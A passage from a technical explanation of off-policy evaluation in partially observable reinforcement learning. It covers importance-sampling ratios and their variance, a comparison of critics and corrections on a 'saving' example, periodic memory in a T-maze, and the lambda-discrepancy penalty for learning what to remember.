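In the saving example, one earlier action is enough because it determines the hidden state. Suppose the target saves with probability 0.8 and the data come from p = 0.2. A visit after saving gets the ratio 4, and a visit after spending gets 0.25. The weights become

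rich: 0.2 × 4 = 0.8

poor: 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.2

The same method shows that the Q-learning table from p = 0.8 is misleading. To evaluate always spending, we give visits after spending the ratio 1/0.2 = 5 and visits after saving the ratio 0. This puts all the weight on poor, and the forecast is 0 instead of 4.8. For always saving, all the weight is on rich, and the forecast is 4. The old data are therefore enough to choose the right action, as long as we evaluate each policy with its own weights.

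The price is variance. With data from p = 0.2 and a target of 0.8, the square of a single ratio averages

0.2 × 4² + 0.8 × 0.25² = 3.25

and each additional action multiplies this by another 3.25. As a rule of thumb, dividing the number of visits by the average squared weight gives the number of equally weighted visits that would be as informative.

| Earlier actions in the weight | Average squared weight | What 10,000 visits are worth |
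|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.25 | 3,077 |
| 2 | 10.6 | 947 |
| 5 | 363 | 28 |
| 10 | about 131,000 | less than 1 |

The histories can be much longer when the data-collecting and target policies are similar. With data from p = 0.8 and a target of 0.85, 10,000 visits still give an effective sample size of about 2,100 after a hundred actions. The trace used for emphatic weightings also contains products of these ratios, but discounting limits the influence of distant actions.

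A practical compromise is to include one more earlier action at a time until the estimates stop changing. In the saving example, the first ratio changes the average reward for spending from 0.6 to 2.4, and further ratios only add noise. This rule can fail in environments like the T-maze, where something that happened long ago matters but the steps since then do not.

The method also requires the probabilities with which the data-gatherer chose its actions, and the data-gatherer must have given every action the target uses a positive probability. If the data-gatherer saw the hidden state, the ratios must use its action probabilities given that state rather than given the observation.

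### Why observation frequencies are not enough

A simpler correction counts how often the target policy and the behavior policy see each observation and multiplies each visit by the ratio of the two frequencies. This avoids long products, but it can't change the weights within an observation. Every visit to o gets the same factor c(o), which cancels:

c(o) d(s,o) / Σ c(o) d(s′,o) = d(s,o) / Σ d(s′,o)

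In the saving example, both policies see the only observation at every step, so the factor is 1 and nothing changes.

In the version with a lamp, the correction helps a little. Suppose the data-gatherer saves with probability 0.2 when the lamp is lit and 0.8 when it is dark, while the target always saves with probability 0.8. The lamp is lit on 57% of steps in the data, and the correction raises this to the target's 78%. The overall weight on rich rises from 0.46 to 0.58, still well below the correct 0.80. The correction doesn't change the weight on rich within each lamp state, which remains 0.72 when the lamp is lit and 0.11 when it is dark. The correct values are 0.92 and 0.36. Reweighting each visit by the ratio for the previous action would correct all of these numbers.

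### Fresh data, a better-informed critic or more memory

The table compares the corrections for evaluating the policy with p = 0.8 using data from the policy with p = 0.2.

| Method | Value of saving | Value of spending |
|---|---|---|
| One-step, no correction | 2.28 | 1.68 |
| One-step, reweighted by observation frequency | 2.28 | 1.68 |
| One-step, reweighted by the previous action | 3.72 | 4.32 |
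| One-step, fresh data from p = 0.8 | 3.72 | 4.32 |
| Critic that sees the hidden state, averaged over the old data | 3.26 | 1.96 |
| Critic that sees the hidden state, averaged over fresh data | 3.86 | 3.76 |
| Full returns, fresh data | 3.86 | 3.76 |

Fresh data from the target policy correct the weights without probability ratios, but they don't remove the error from bootstrapping. They also go out of date when the policy changes. If the learner moves from p = 0.8 to p = 0.9, the weight on rich changes by 0.1, and after a large change the old data may be badly misleading. Fresh data are therefore the natural choice when experience is easy to collect and the policy changes in small steps.

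A critic that is given the hidden state during training, usually in a simulator, learns the correct state-level values even from the old data, provided its targets use the target policy's action probabilities. But the policy still doesn't have access to the state, so those values have to be averaged over the hidden states, and averaging over the old data brings back the wrong weights. Combining such a critic with fresh visits gives the best results. Lambrechts and colleagues point out that many recent successes of reinforcement learning, including the magnetic control of tokamak plasmas, used a critic of this kind.

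Neither method enables the finished policy to distinguish the rich state from the poor one, but memory does. In the saving example, the last action reveals the hidden state, so the weights no longer matter if the learner remembers that action.

Choosing what to remember is the hard part. *Periodic agent-state based Q-learning for POMDPs* describes a T-shaped maze with a corridor of 2n squares. An agent that relies on a window of recent observations and actions needs a window of more than 2n steps to reach the goal. A policy that repeats a three-step cycle can reach it for any n, and needs to track only the time step.

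In another of its examples, the best policy has a value of 10, while the best deterministic policy that sees only the current observation has a value of 4.02. Adding a three-phase clock raises this to 7.48, and a nine-phase clock raises it to 9.61. A four-phase clock reaches only 6.18, because a four-step cycle cannot reproduce a three-step one. A longer cycle is guaranteed to do at least as well as a shorter one only if its length is a multiple of the shorter one's.

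A learner can also use the lambda discrepancy to find out what to remember. The paper that introduced it added two value estimates with different λ to a recurrent neural network, which updates its memory at each step, and penalized the difference between them. The networks were trained with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common policy gradient method, on four large tasks with 30 runs each: Battleship, a version of Pac-Man with short-range sensors, and two sizes of RockSample, where the agent collects rocks with the help of a noisy sensor. On all four, networks with the penalty learned faster and reached significantly better final results than the same networks without it. In the larger RockSample task, the networks without the penalty learned to leave immediately for a reward of 10 and never improved on that.

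The improvement probably comes from the penalty and not from the additional value estimate, because a variant with two estimates and no penalty never came out best when the researchers tuned the settings. The theorems about the discrepancy don't cover this use, because the penalty compares state values instead of action values, long before they have converged. A small penalty at the end of training is therefore not evidence that the memory is sufficient, and it is safer to repeat the checks on the finished network's action values.
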